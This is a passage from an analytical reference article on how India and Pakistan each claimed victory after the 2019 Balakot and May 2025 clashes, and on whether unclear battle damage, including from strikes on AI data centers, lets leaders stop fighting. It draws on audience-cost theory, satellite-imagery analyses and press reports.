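# Dual victory claims and face-saving exits in clashes between nuclear-armed states, and whether strikes on AI data centers would allow them

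## What a face-saving exit is, and how unclear damage could provide one

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, have twice in recent years struck each other from the air and stopped within days. The first clash followed an Indian air strike near the Pakistani town of Balakot in February 2019, and the second lasted four days in May 2025. After each one, both governments told their people that they had won. South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security with ties to the Stimson Center in Washington, describes the result of May 2025 as "a logical impossibility" in which two states fought to an inconclusive end and each convinced its public that it had won.

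Confusion about what the strikes had hit may have helped end the fighting, because as long as nobody could establish the damage, each leader could claim success and call off his forces. The question matters beyond South Asia because a future clash might involve strikes on AI data centers, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. It is not obvious that such a strike would let both leaders claim enough success to stop fighting.

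| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear dyad | A pair of rival states that both have nuclear weapons | India and Pakistan |
| Limited clash | Fighting between two states that both keep well below full-scale war | One air raid, one raid in reply, then a halt |
| Face-saving exit | A way to stop fighting that a leader can present at home as something other than defeat | A prime minister announces that the enemy has learned its lesson and the operation is over |
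| Dual victory claims | Each side publicly says that it won the same clash | In 2019 India pointed to its air strike, Pakistan to the Indian pilot it had captured |
| Battle-damage information | Whatever people know about what a strike hit and how badly, from official claims, imagery, wreckage or witnesses | A villager's phone video of a crater |
| Commercial satellite imagery | Pictures that non-government satellite operators sell or release, which outsiders can use to check official claims | A picture of an airfield on the morning after a raid |

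### Why stopping is hard

A leader who threatens or starts something and then backs down can lose political support at home. Political scientists call such losses audience costs. For example, a president who vows to destroy a rival's missile base and then calls off the attack may lose the next election over it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) formally models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who would never really fight therefore has reason to drop out early, so staying in is some evidence of how far a leader will go. In the model, once a crisis has begun, the visible balance of military power has no direct effect on who backs down. The leader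 who faces the stronger audience at home is always less likely to do so.

The same mechanism can trap leaders. If the penalty for quitting grows for long enough, quitting becomes worse for a leader than fighting, and one who would have settled on the first day prefers war on the tenth.

The political penalty for backing down may not rise steadily in practice. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, reports that Michael Tomz tested this in 2007 and found no evidence that displays of force before a conflict increase the penalty. Tomz did find that it is larger once fighting has started, and this is the finding that matters for India and Pakistan, whose leaders had already opened fire. Scholars also disagree about whether publics punish the broken promise itself or simply hate to see their country humiliated. The distinction matters little for a face-saving exit, because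 either grievance disappears if the public believes its side won, regardless of what the bombs actually hit.

### Leaving the other side a way out

The economist Thomas Schelling looked at the trap from the opponent's side. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, he retells how the Greek general Xenophon, when he had to charge a hill, left the defenders a way to escape. Most of the chapter concerns the opposite manoeuvre, burning one's own bridges so that the enemy believes one cannot retreat. A commitment that a leader could cancel with a sentence would frighten nobody, so talking one's way out is always somewhat difficult, but it is easier if the opponent cooperates.

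Schelling gives an example of each kind of behaviour. When the United States put Cuba under naval quarantine in October 1962 and demanded the removal of Soviet missiles there, Moscow's first statement accused Washington of piracy and of dictating to the Cubans, and did not directly address the demand. Schelling read this as an effort to shrink the Soviet commitment, because an American affront to Cuba called for a protest, whereas a direct Soviet-American confrontation would have called for a firm Soviet response. His contrasting example is Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek held with American backing. From 1958 Beijing kept up enough military pressure that any American disengagement would look like a retreat under duress.

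He also observed that a threat is useless without a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other man a choice only if he believes that standing still will keep him alive. An exit also needs an assurance, because a leader who expects another raid tomorrow gains little by stopping today. The Stimson Center recounts that India's director general of military operations gave one publicly in September 2016. He announced raids on militants across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and said that they had ended and that India had no plans to continue them.

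### When enemies keep each other's secrets

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, extended the argument from what leaders say to what they leave unsaid. In *Facing Off and Saving Face*, Carson (2015) studied the air war over Korea, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought Western forces. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a set of reviews of Carson's later book edited by Goddard (2020), John Schuessler writes that the Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to spring 1953 and, according to Soviet records, shot down 1,097 aircraft. American intelligence quickly noticed the Soviet involvement, but Washington said nothing. According to Lawfare's review of the book, the secret lasted until intelligence documents were released half a century later.

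Each government knew what the other was doing, so the secrecy was aimed at everyone else. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of a "backstage", where adversaries can exceed the limits of a war without creating pressure to escalate further. He calls this "tacit collusion" because neither side has to negotiate it. Part of the pressure comes from hawks at home. Shulsky (2019), in *Secret Wars*, explains Carson's argument that keeping quiet spares both leaderships public demands to win by whatever means necessary, and the accompanying risk of a settlement that makes them lose face. The rest of the pressure comes from misreading the other side's intentions, which a rival helps prevent by hiding its intervention, since this signals that it wants the war to stay limited. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson*, Carson named forced or unwanted escalation as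 the one thing both adversaries cared about enough to cooperate on.

Carson counts his theory as right about both outcome and process in 12 of 16 interventions. The reviewers in the roundtable that Goddard introduced had objections. Dan Reiter wondered why a fig leaf should work when everybody knows what it hides. Schuessler saw a tension in the premises. If escalation is so ruinous that every major power wants to avoid it, it is hard to see why hawks who demand it have so much influence, or why rivals find it so difficult to tell each other that they want to keep the conflict limited.

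Carson's cases also differ from the South Asian ones because they concern who was fighting. In 2019 and 2025 everyone knew that, and the argument was over what the weapons had hit. Some of his cases come closer, since they involve interventions that governments refused to acknowledge long after the press had exposed them. But applying his findings about hidden participants to disputed damage is an inference that his evidence does not cover.

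### A condition for stopping

These arguments can be combined into a simple condition. It is this reference's own device, and neither Fearon nor Schelling nor Carson proposed it. A leader stops fighting if there is some account of events that

(a) no evidence trusted by his own public contradicts, and

(b) is worth more to him than fighting on.

Both leaders need such an account. The two accounts need not agree with each other, but neither may itself force the other side to reply. In symbols, let $C$ be the set of accounts that satisfy (a), $S(x)$ the value to the leader of stopping with account $x$, and $F$ the value of fighting on. He stops when

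$$\max_{x \in C} S(x) > F.$$

The rule about forcing a reply comes in because what one leader says in public can change $S$ for the other.

In an invented example, state A bombs an airbase in state B, saying that it will destroy the base, and B responds with a raid of its own. Each leader's position the day before the bombing counts as zero. Fighting on is worth −4 to A's leader and −5 to B's. A's leader says that the base is in ruins, which is worth +3 to him if his public believes it. B's leader says that A's raid missed and that his own pilots hit back, which is worth +2 to him. At most one of them is right about the base, but both stop because each does better by claiming success and stopping than by fighting on.

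Then a satellite company publishes a sharp photograph that both publics trust. It shows the hangars still standing and the craters in a field. A's leader can no longer claim to have hit the base, so his best way to stop fighting is to admit failure, which is worth −6 to him. Fighting on is now better for him, and he sends the bombers back.

| Situation | A's leader: stop / fight on | B's leader: stop / fight on | Result |
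|---|---|---|---|
| Damage unclear | +3 / −4 | +2 / −5 | Both stop |
| Photograph shows the base intact | −6 / −4 | +2 / −5 | A fights on |
| Photograph shows the base in ruins | +3 / −4 | −8 / −5 | B fights on |
| Damage unclear, but A boasts that B begged for mercy | +4 / −4 | −6 / −5 | B fights on |
| Photograph shows the base intact, and nuclear war looks closer | −6 / −9 | +2 / −10 | Both stop |

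In this example, a clear picture of the damage removes one leader's exit whether it shows that the raid succeeded or failed, but only because both publics believe it. If people in A dismiss foreign satellite pictures as forgeries, A's leader keeps his +3. Even without a photograph, the boast about begging earns A's leader one extra point and makes stopping intolerable for B's leader. Unclear damage is not always necessary, because when nuclear war looks close enough, A's leader stops even though everyone can see that his raid failed.

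Anyone who picks the numbers afterwards can make the device fit any outcome. Part (a) can at least be checked, because we can find out what evidence was circulating and which publics believed it. Part (b) is much harder to check, because leaders seldom reveal what fighting on was worth to them.

### Four routes to an exit

Leaders can satisfy the condition in several ways, and unclear damage is only one of them.

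The struck side can deny that an attack took place, so that it owes no reply. After India announced its raids of September 2016, the Pakistani military denied that they had happened. The Stimson Center judged that this denial ruled out any need for a military response, but that is an analyst's reading of a public statement, and the analyst cites no Pakistani decision-maker confirming it. Denial leaves the attacker free to boast about the raid, but it requires a raid that leaves little for journalists to photograph.

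The attacker can also stay silent. The struck government can then let the matter drop without seeming to accept an insult, and its public may never ask for revenge. The Soviet pilots over Korea are the closest case so far, though they were there for years. Because a silent attacker gets no credit at home, this option suits a government that cares more about the result than about public approval.

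When damage is disputed, both sides agree that a strike took place but disagree about what it did. Indian officials treated Balakot as a success, while Khalid Kidwai, a retired Pakistani general, called it "a single unsuccessful airstrike". The worked example follows this route, which is also the one that a good photograph of the damage could most easily undermine.

Finally, each side can succeed in a different phase of the fighting. In May 2025, according to an article in South Asian Voices, Pakistan emphasized the Indian aircraft it claimed to have shot down early on, while India emphasized its later strikes on Pakistani airbases. Both accounts could be true, even with perfect imagery of both events. This route depends on a fortunate order of events, which the article warns future conflicts may not repeat. Two victory speeches after a clash therefore do not show that unclear damage ended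 it, because the speeches would be much the same if all the damage were public.

### Punishing and disabling

How much a photograph matters also depends on what the strike was for. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling wrote that when a state hurts another to persuade it, the damage matters only for its influence on somebody's behaviour, which comes from the expectation of more. By this reasoning, a strike to punish achieves its purpose once people see that it took place, as when a government bombs a militant camp to show that it will retaliate for attacks on its soldiers. A strike to disable, such as bombing a reactor to keep a rival from making plutonium, achieves its purpose only if the target stops working.

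Suppose that A's leader in the example had only wanted to punish. When the photograph of the intact hangars appears, he can say that his aircraft flew deep into enemy territory and will do so again if necessary. The craters in the field are evidence that they got there. That account might be worth +1 to him, so he stops.

If A's leader needed the base out of action, satisfying his public is no longer enough. He has to know whether the base still works, so unclear damage becomes a reason to strike again. Another raid might finish the job, so fighting on may now be worth +4 to him instead of −4, which beats the +3 he would get from a victory speech. B's leader makes things worse if he saves face in the usual way, by claiming that nothing important was hit, because he reassures his own public but also tells A that the job is unfinished. His account then itself forces A to act, which the condition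 rules out.

An attack on an AI data center could be of either kind. An attacker who wants to halt the training of a model also has to worry about checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model that engineers can use to resume training elsewhere. Because such copies may exist, the attacker could not tell from a burnt-out building whether the attack had succeeded.

Secrecy has a similar limit, because an intervention stays covert only if it stays fairly small, as Reiter pointed out in the roundtable on Carson's book. In October 1950 China wanted to rescue North Korea, which United Nations forces had already overrun. A small force could not have done that, so China intervened massively and openly, accepting the risk of American attacks on its own territory.

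### Other reasons to stop

None of this shows that leaders in any actual clash stopped because the damage was unclear. They may have stopped because fighting on had become less attractive, which could happen for at least three reasons.

One is outside pressure. The Stimson Center credits the easing of the 2019 crisis to the return of the captured pilot and "some quiet international mediation". President Trump was already telling reporters in Hanoi on 28 February that there was good news from India and Pakistan.

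Another explanation is fear of nuclear war. Kidwai maintained that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had deterred India from going any further in 2019, while the Indian side concluded that it had called Pakistan's bluff. In 2025 neither government made an explicit nuclear threat, but South Asian Voices cites reports of a meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. The reported meeting alarmed other governments and added to their pressure for restraint, so the nuclear and diplomatic explanations are hard to separate.

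The last is military limits. An air force may have hit all the targets it could reach with tolerable losses, may have lost more aircraft than it expected, or may be running short of the missiles it would need for another night. A leader in that position would want to stop even if the damage were fully and publicly documented, and would have every reason to call the result a victory.

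## Balakot, February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in a convoy near Pulwama, in Indian-governed Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who faced a general election in April and May, had promised vengeance. Within fifteen days of the attack, India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory, fought an air battle and ended the fighting.

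### From the bombing to the pilot's return

At about 3.30 a.m. on 26 February, Indian Mirage 2000 fighters dropped bombs in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province outside disputed Kashmir. According to Sevea (2019), in *India-Pakistan Standoff*, Indian aircraft had not crossed the border to bomb anything since the 1971 war. The jets targeted a religious school on Jaba Top, a hilltop about 10 kilometres south of the town of Balakot. India believed Jaish-e-Mohammed trained fighters at the school.

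Pakistan announced the raid before India did. At 7.42 a.m. Major General Asif Ghafoor, the military's spokesman, tweeted that Indian aircraft had crossed the Line of Control and gone back. He later told reporters that the aircraft had jettisoned their bombs over uninhabited ground when Pakistani fighters challenged them. In 2016 Pakistan had denied that India's raids took place. By tweeting little more than four hours after the 2019 raid, Ghafoor gave up the option of denying it.

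India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, gave the Indian version later that day in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019 on the Strike* (2019). He called the raid a "non-military preemptive action". By calling it non-military, he signaled to Pakistan's generals that India had aimed at militants and not at them, and "preemptive" meant the raid was intended to prevent another suicide attack, which he said credible intelligence had warned of. He also said the bombs had killed "a very large number" of militants, trainers and senior commanders, but admitted a few sentences later that the government was still awaiting further details.

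Pakistan replied on 27 February with daylight air strikes on the Indian side of the Line of Control. In a statement that the Indian news site ThePrint published in full, Pakistan's Foreign Office said the sole purpose was to show Pakistan's "right, will and capability for self defence". It also said "We have no intention of escalation", but that Pakistan was fully prepared to escalate if forced. Ghafoor said the pilots locked on to six targets to show that they could hit them, then deliberately bombed open ground nearby (Reuters, in Ahram Online's *Pakistan military says wants to avoid escalation with India*, 2019).

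Ghafoor's account suited a government that wanted to stop, because photographs could hardly disprove it. A picture of craters in an empty field would only have confirmed it. Indian officials said the bombs had fallen inside military installations, but neither side claimed they had killed anyone on the ground.

Indian fighters took off to intercept the Pakistani ones. Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21, and Pakistani troops captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. Ghafoor claimed that Pakistan had also shot down a second Indian aircraft, while India claimed that Varthaman had shot down an American-built Pakistani F-16 before his own plane was hit. That same morning, an Indian Mi-17 helicopter crashed at Budgam, near Srinagar in Indian-held Kashmir.

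Neither government said outright that it had finished. In 2016 India said publicly that it had no plans to continue its raids, but Gokhale's 2019 statement contained no such assurance. The Stimson Center nevertheless takes the Indian and Pakistani statements as clear signs that neither side was keen to go further, because both governments stressed their own success and their care to avoid civilian casualties. India's foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, said more directly during talks in China on 27 February that India wanted to avoid any "further escalation of the situation", Arab News reported.

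Pakistan sent Varthaman home on 1 March, calling his release a "gesture of peace" and setting no public conditions. The air strikes were over, although the two militaries stayed on alert. According to The War Zone's *We Cut Through The Conflicting Claims And Misinformation Surrounding India’s Strikes* (2019), artillery fire across the Line of Control continued, and both countries halted commercial flights along their border. On 7 March the Indian air force announced that it was still keeping "a strict vigil in the skies". Dating the end of the crisis to 1 March is somewhat arbitrary, but by then each side had carried out its strike and Pakistan had released its prisoner.

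### What people knew on 1 March

The public learned many of the most embarrassing facts after that date.

| Claim or event | Public by 1 March 2019 | Public later |
|---|---|---|
| India: the raid killed "a very large number" of militants at the school | Reporters had found craters and little damage. Two satellite analyses dated 1 March showed the buildings standing. India had released no images | Sharper satellite pictures, released by 6 March, showed roofs without visible damage. Pakistan's army took journalists inside the site more than a month after the raid |
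| India: Varthaman shot down a Pakistani F-16 | Pakistan denied it. India had displayed part of a missile that only Pakistan's F-16s can carry | In early April two unnamed US officials said that a count had found no F-16 missing. The US Defense Department then said that it was unaware of any such investigation |
| Pakistan: its air force shot down two Indian aircraft | Pakistan had shown the wreck of one and captured one pilot | Nobody independent has corroborated the second |
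| India: its helicopter crashed at Budgam | The crash was public, but India had not acknowledged its cause | On 4 October India's air chief admitted that an Indian missile had brought it down |
| Pakistan: its pilots deliberately hit open ground | India said that the bombs had fallen inside military installations | On 12 March Sevea still could not determine what the six targets were |

The governments presumably knew more. Pakistan's army controlled the hilltop and could count its own F-16s, and India could count its own losses. But each side knew little about the damage it had done to the other. India could not send anyone to inspect the school, for example, so its leaders may have believed their own claims if their intelligence on the results was poor.

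### How outsiders checked the hillside

Ghafoor, who had an interest in showing that the bombs had missed, tweeted the first pictures on the morning of the raid. They showed a wooded slope and some bomb fragments, but someone had to confirm that they came from the right hillside before anyone could use them as evidence of a miss. *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* is a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates such events with public evidence. Its analysts matched clusters of trees and buildings in local footage against satellite images and concluded that the bombs had fallen near Jaba Top.

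DFRLab then compared Planet Labs satellite images from 25 and 27 February, the days before and after the raid. The images showed slight changes to the woodland but none to the buildings. The craters were about 100 metres from the nearest structures. DFRLab acknowledged that vegetation and low resolution could hide structural damage, but considered this highly improbable.

Nathan Ruser, a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reached much the same result by another method. Healthy vegetation stands out in infrared imagery, so an explosion that strips a patch of hillside leaves a visible gap. In The Wire, an Indian news site, Ruser identified three such gaps between 150 and 200 metres from the edge of the facility. They matched photographs taken by local journalists. He concluded that India's claim of a very large number of dead was "likely false".

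According to the footnotes in Sevea's paper, both analyses appeared on 1 March, the day Pakistan released the pilot, which was too late to affect most of the decisions that ended the fighting. Sevea records that journalists from Reuters, the BBC and Al Jazeera had already reached the area on the day of the raid and seen little damage to buildings. Al Jazeera reported on 28 February that the bombs had hit uninhabited areas and a farmer's field. Indians could therefore have learned before Varthaman returned home that the raid might have missed.

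Reuters then published a better image, a Planet Labs picture from 4 March. The Daily Star's *More holes found in Indian narrative*, which carried the Reuters report, describes the site as virtually unchanged since April 2018. India's foreign and defence ministries did not answer Reuters's questions. European Space Imaging then released an even sharper image, taken on 27 February, in which each pixel covers about half a metre. In the company's *Satellite Imagery confirms India missed target in Pakistan airstrike* (2019), its managing director said that the buildings had no scorching and "no large distinguishable holes" in their roofs. GeoConnexion carried the announcement under the same title on 6 March, five days after the pilot's return.

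Analysts at the defence publisher Jane's also saw no damage to the main group of structures in the images of 27 February, according to The Citizen's *Jane’s Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military*. Their agreement with the other analysts is not fully independent, since several of them used same-day images from the same satellites. The findings also match photographs taken on the ground, which is stronger evidence than the agreement among analysts.

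### Why a precise bomb might miss

Indian defence sources had told the press that the aircraft carried SPICE-2000s, Israeli guidance kits that make an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb precise. The fins in Ghafoor's photographs appeared to match that weapon. Ruser gave its "circular error probable" as 3 metres, which means that half of all bombs should land within 3 metres of their aim point. Fewer than 0.2 percent should miss by more than 10 metres. The craters at Jaba Top were dozens of times farther from the target than 3 metres.

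India may have missed on purpose. On 1 March, Ruser found it plausible that India had designed the strike mainly to satisfy a domestic audience while avoiding casualties to keep the conflict small. If so, Indians would have taken the leak about the bombs to mean that such an accurate weapon could not have missed, while Pakistani decision-makers would have inferred that India had chosen not to hit anything. Ruser did not rule out a targeting error.

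He and two colleagues later argued in "India's strike on Balakot", published in ASPI's *The Strategist*, that the miss was an error. They noticed that all three bombs missed by similar distances and in nearly the same direction. If each weapon had malfunctioned separately, the craters should have been scattered around the target. The shared offset suggests that somebody gave all three bombs slightly wrong coordinates.

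They thought an error in height best explained why the bombs missed. A GPS receiver calculates height above a smooth model of the Earth, while many maps give height above sea level. In north-eastern Pakistan the two differ by about 33 metres. A planner who confused them could have aimed each bomb at a point 33 metres above a roof. The bomb would have passed exactly through that point and continued down its sloping path into the valley behind.

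A small error in height can become a large one on the ground if the target is on a ridge. Let $h$ be the height error, $\theta$ the angle at which the bomb descends and $\phi$ the angle at which the ground falls away behind the target. The bomb comes down beyond the target at a horizontal distance of

$$x = \frac{h}{\tan\theta - \tan\phi}.$$

If the bomb descends at 30 degrees, a 33-metre height error makes it land 57 metres too far on flat ground, or about 155 metres too far if the ground falls away at 20 degrees. These angles are invented, but the calculation shows that the proposed mistake could produce a miss of the observed size. Ruser and his colleagues presented the mistake only as a possible explanation, since a strike that combined French jets, Israeli weapons, American GPS and perhaps older Indian maps could have gone wrong in other ways.

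A deliberate miss would mean that India planned from the start to leave its own claim unverifiable. If the miss was an accident, India meant to kill many people at the school, and had it succeeded, Pakistan might have found it much harder to call its own reply sufficient. The similar offsets are some evidence against random failure, but they don't show what the planners intended, because the wrong coordinates could have been entered by mistake or on purpose.

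### The case for an unseen hit

Indian commentators had a serious reply to the satellite pictures. In *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment*, Agarkhedkar argued that outsiders were looking for the wrong kind of damage. A penetrating bomb makes a small hole in the roof and explodes inside, killing the people there, but the walls may stay up and the building can look almost normal from above.

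Earlier cases supported Agarkhedkar's position. After the Second World War, American investigators compared wartime damage estimates with what they found on the ground and learned that photo analysts had struggled to assess damage from bombs that exploded well below a roof. The Gulf War produced similar complaints. He also pointed to an Israeli strike on a hangar at Syria's T-4 airbase in April 2018. The hangar looked relatively intact from outside, but photographs from inside showed almost complete destruction.

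The Indian air force, he wrote, had given the government twelve radar images that it said showed entry holes in the roofs, and officials had shown such images to several journalists. He also cited reports that Indian signals intelligence had detected 300 active mobile phones at Jaba Top before the raid, and the journalist Francesca Marino, whose sources put the dead at 40 to 50. Air Chief Marshal B.S. Dhanoa insisted, "If we plan to hit the target, we hit the target", and said that the air force counted targets, not casualties.

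The argument is hard to dismiss entirely, because with half-metre pixels a hole not much wider than a bomb might fill only a pixel or two, and an analyst could miss it. Ruser and his colleagues answered that even a bomb with less explosive would leave damage that they could identify in the European images. The theory of a penetrating bomb also does not explain the craters in the wood. For it to be true, other bombs must have hit the buildings while three missed. That is possible in principle, since outsiders did not know how many bombs India had dropped, but it is much more complicated than a simple miss.

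Pakistan made its denial harder to believe by restricting access to the site. Ghafoor had invited ambassadors, United Nations observers and even Indians to visit, then immediately added that the weather did not permit travel. Reporters could see the craters on the slope but could not enter the school. Agarkhedkar writes that the army twice called off visits, citing "security concerns", and waited more than a month before taking eight journalists inside. Tarpaulins covered parts of the site during that visit, and the army kept the visitors away from those parts.

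Agarkhedkar thought this looked like an attempt to hide bomb damage. But the army may also have wanted to keep journalists away from an undamaged seminary if it wanted to deny sheltering militants. Sevea notes that a signboard on the road listed the school as being under the tutelage of Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed. The group's reported reaction is equally ambiguous. In an audio recording attributed to it, a speaker acknowledged that India had targeted the facility but said that nobody had died.

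The public evidence suggests that at least three bombs missed, and it gives no good reason to believe that hundreds of people died. The evidence that nobody died is weaker.

### The missing F-16

India said that Varthaman had shot down an F-16 in the air battle, but nobody could produce the wreckage. Pakistan denied losing an F-16 and said that none had taken part. On 28 February, Indian officers displayed a fragment of an AIM-120C-5, an American air-to-air missile. The War Zone explained that only Pakistan's F-16s could carry that missile, so they must have been involved somehow, but the fragment did not show that India had shot one down.

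Pakistan had a motive for denial besides pride. Its use of F-16s against India might have violated the American terms of sale, and Washington was looking into it.

In early April, *Foreign Policy* reported that American personnel had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. The story cited two unnamed US defence officials, according to a Bloomberg report in TIME. One of them said that Pakistan had asked for the count, according to The Wire. The magazine's reporter, Lara Seligman, suggested that Varthaman might have locked on to an F-16, fired, and honestly believed in the heat of combat that he had hit it.

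The Indian air force responded with electronic signatures and radio transcripts, which it called "irrefutable". Good Authority's *Did India shoot down a Pakistani F-16 in February?* (2019) reported on 17 April that some American and Indian analysts called this evidence circumstantial. A senior Pakistani air force official told Asia Times that the remains of the MiG's missiles were evidence against the Indian claim, because two of them had exploded on the ground after the burning aircraft crashed.

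The American count then became somewhat less credible. The Quint, another Indian news site, reported that the US Defense Department was not aware of any investigation into missing F-16s, and the State Department declined to discuss the matter. This was not quite a retraction, since the press office could have been unaware of a count that other officials carried out. Good Authority also noted that nobody had leaked anything to contradict the original story. But the best evidence against India's claim still came from two anonymous people, and it became public about five weeks after the crisis ended.

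Pakistan's claim to have shot down a second Indian aircraft was no better supported. On 27 February, *PAF strikes at non-military targets across LoC; shoots down two IAF planes*, a report by the state news agency Associated Press of Pakistan, quoted Ghafoor as saying that one aircraft had fallen on each side of the Line of Control. Pakistan later described the second as a Su-30 fighter. An Indian military aircraft did crash on the Indian side that morning, but it was the Mi-17 helicopter.

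### Two victories from the same week

India could claim success even if the raid had killed no militants. On 9 March, when the unflattering satellite pictures were already public, the foreign ministry's spokesperson said that the raid had "achieved the intended objective" and had shown India's "firm resolve" against cross-border terrorism (Embassy of India, Cairo, *Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation*, 2019). On 26 February, Gokhale had presented the raid as a way to kill people who were preparing an imminent attack. That was close to a strike to disable, which fails if the trainees survive, whereas the spokesperson described a strike to punish, which only required Indian aircraft to come and bomb.

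Some outside commentators also preferred the second standard. The Strategist's *Delivering the message* criticised the international press for its obsession with casualties and aircraft, and called the precise details "irrelevant in the big picture". It argued that the important thing was that India had crossed a line. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) linked the raid to a policy some called "offensive defence", under which Modi sought to escape the limits nuclear weapons had placed on India's responses to terrorist attacks. Joshi's *Five Years of Balakot* (2024) still argued that the raid had called Pakistan's nuclear red lines into question.

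India's most durable victory claim rested on the fact that its aircraft had bombed undisputed Pakistani territory. Both sides accepted this, since Ghafoor himself had announced it. Indian officials did not withdraw the claim about casualties, but they no longer needed it.

Pakistan also had an undisputed fact to cite, its capture of the Indian pilot Varthaman. Sevea thought that Prime Minister Imran Khan and the generals wanted to convince Pakistanis that the Indian intrusion was not a failure of their military, and that their air force was a match for India's. The capture helped them argue both points. In May 2019 Pakistan's air chief told an audience in Islamabad that his force had given a "befitting reply" to the enemy's misadventure.

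Releasing him also let Khan, who had been inviting India to talks in televised speeches, appear as the leader who wanted peace. It removed a reason for Indians to demand more force, because a pilot in a Pakistani cell would have been a continuing grievance. India gave Varthaman a hero's welcome. He featured in both countries' claims of victory, in Pakistan's as a prisoner it had generously freed and in India's as the pilot who had shot down a superior aircraft.

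Commentators at the time disagreed about whether the confusion was helping. Ruser thought that both governments seemed to have been looking for a way out throughout the crisis, and that strong Indian statements combined with a harmless raid could satisfy voters without forcing Pakistan to escalate. About a week later, The War Zone warned that conflicting claims might instead make each side feel it had to prove it was serious, and that false stories could keep inflaming the public until both countries accepted one clear account. The two countries never agreed on an account, and the air strikes did not resume. This counts against The War Zone's prediction, but it doesn't show whether confusion influenced the leaders' decision to stop.

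### The election

Modi made the raid a theme of his campaign while evidence against its success accumulated. At rallies he said that his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), unlike the opposition Congress, would "take the fight against terrorists into their homes". Amit Shah, the party's president, told a crowd in early March that the air strikes had killed "over 250" terrorists, although the government had never published a death toll. Modi also used the loss of the MiG to his advantage, saying the outcome would have been different if Varthaman had been flying a Rafale, the French fighter whose purchase had led to corruption allegations against his government.

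Good Authority reported in mid-April that surveys showed a modest rise in support for Modi and the BJP. The satellite analyses had been available for more than six weeks by then, but they evidently had not discredited the claim in India. The surveys do not show whether this was because many voters did not believe the analyses or because voters cared more that India had hit back.

According to the same article, if the doubts spread, the government risked voters concluding that India had nothing to show for the raid except a lost warplane, a captured pilot, a wrecked helicopter and six dead servicemen. The helicopter was perhaps the loss most dangerous to the government, because Pakistan had not shot it down. Rumours of friendly fire were circulating by 7 March, when The War Zone found nothing to confirm them. By mid-April, journalists were reporting that an Indian air-defence missile had hit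 the helicopter.

Voting ran from 11 April to 19 May. In April, the defence analyst Ajai Shukla reported political pressure on the air force to delay its inquiry's final report, according to The Wire's *IAF Confirms Budgam Chopper Crash Was Caused by 'Friendly Fire'*. The air force denied this. Days after voting ended, it moved to press charges against officers involved.

The inquiry concluded in August, according to Dawn's *Shooting down our own chopper 'big mistake'* (2019). Air traffic control had told the helicopter to return to base. Its identification signal was reportedly switched off, and the crew of an Indian missile battery may have mistaken it for a Pakistani drone. The missile killed six air force personnel and a civilian. At a press conference on 4 October, seven months after the crisis, the new air chief, Rakesh Kumar Singh Bhadauria, called the shootdown a "big mistake" and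 repeated that Pakistan had lost an F-16.

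## The four-day conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors reported that the attackers picked out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan, and most observers expected India to respond with force, as it had with its raids in 2016 and 2019. India attacked on 7 May, and the two countries fought until the afternoon of 10 May.

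Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, reconstructed the fighting in *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025). He published it on 28 May, days before India first admitted losing aircraft, and parts of it are now out of date. Clary found that, for the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and both attacked with drones. He found no evidence that any piloted aircraft had entered the other country's airspace, so neither side could capture a pilot as Pakistan had in 2019.

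### 7 May: nine sites and several jets

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. Seven were close to Indian-held territory. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, are cities deep in Punjab with decades-old links to the militant groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and many people had assumed India would consider them too sensitive to hit.

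Clary sees the strikes more as a signal to Pakistan than as an attempt to weaken the groups, which makes them punitive. India hit no Pakistani military targets, and its spokesperson called the operation "focused, measured, and non-escalatory".

India may have lost aircraft because that restraint left Pakistan's air defences untouched. An October 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis cites accounts that at least 125 fighter jets from the two sides took part in the air battle that followed, all firing from a distance. Pakistan said within hours that it had shot down five Indian jets, and soon raised the figure to six.

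Journalists could check this because the wreckage fell in India, where local people filmed it. The Washington Post reviewed more than a dozen images and videos and reported, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), that the debris was consistent with a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, French-made jets that Pakistan does not fly. The Post found three crash sites, and Reuters quoted local officials as saying that three jets had come down in Indian-held Kashmir alone. Clary concluded that there was evidence for up to four Indian losses.

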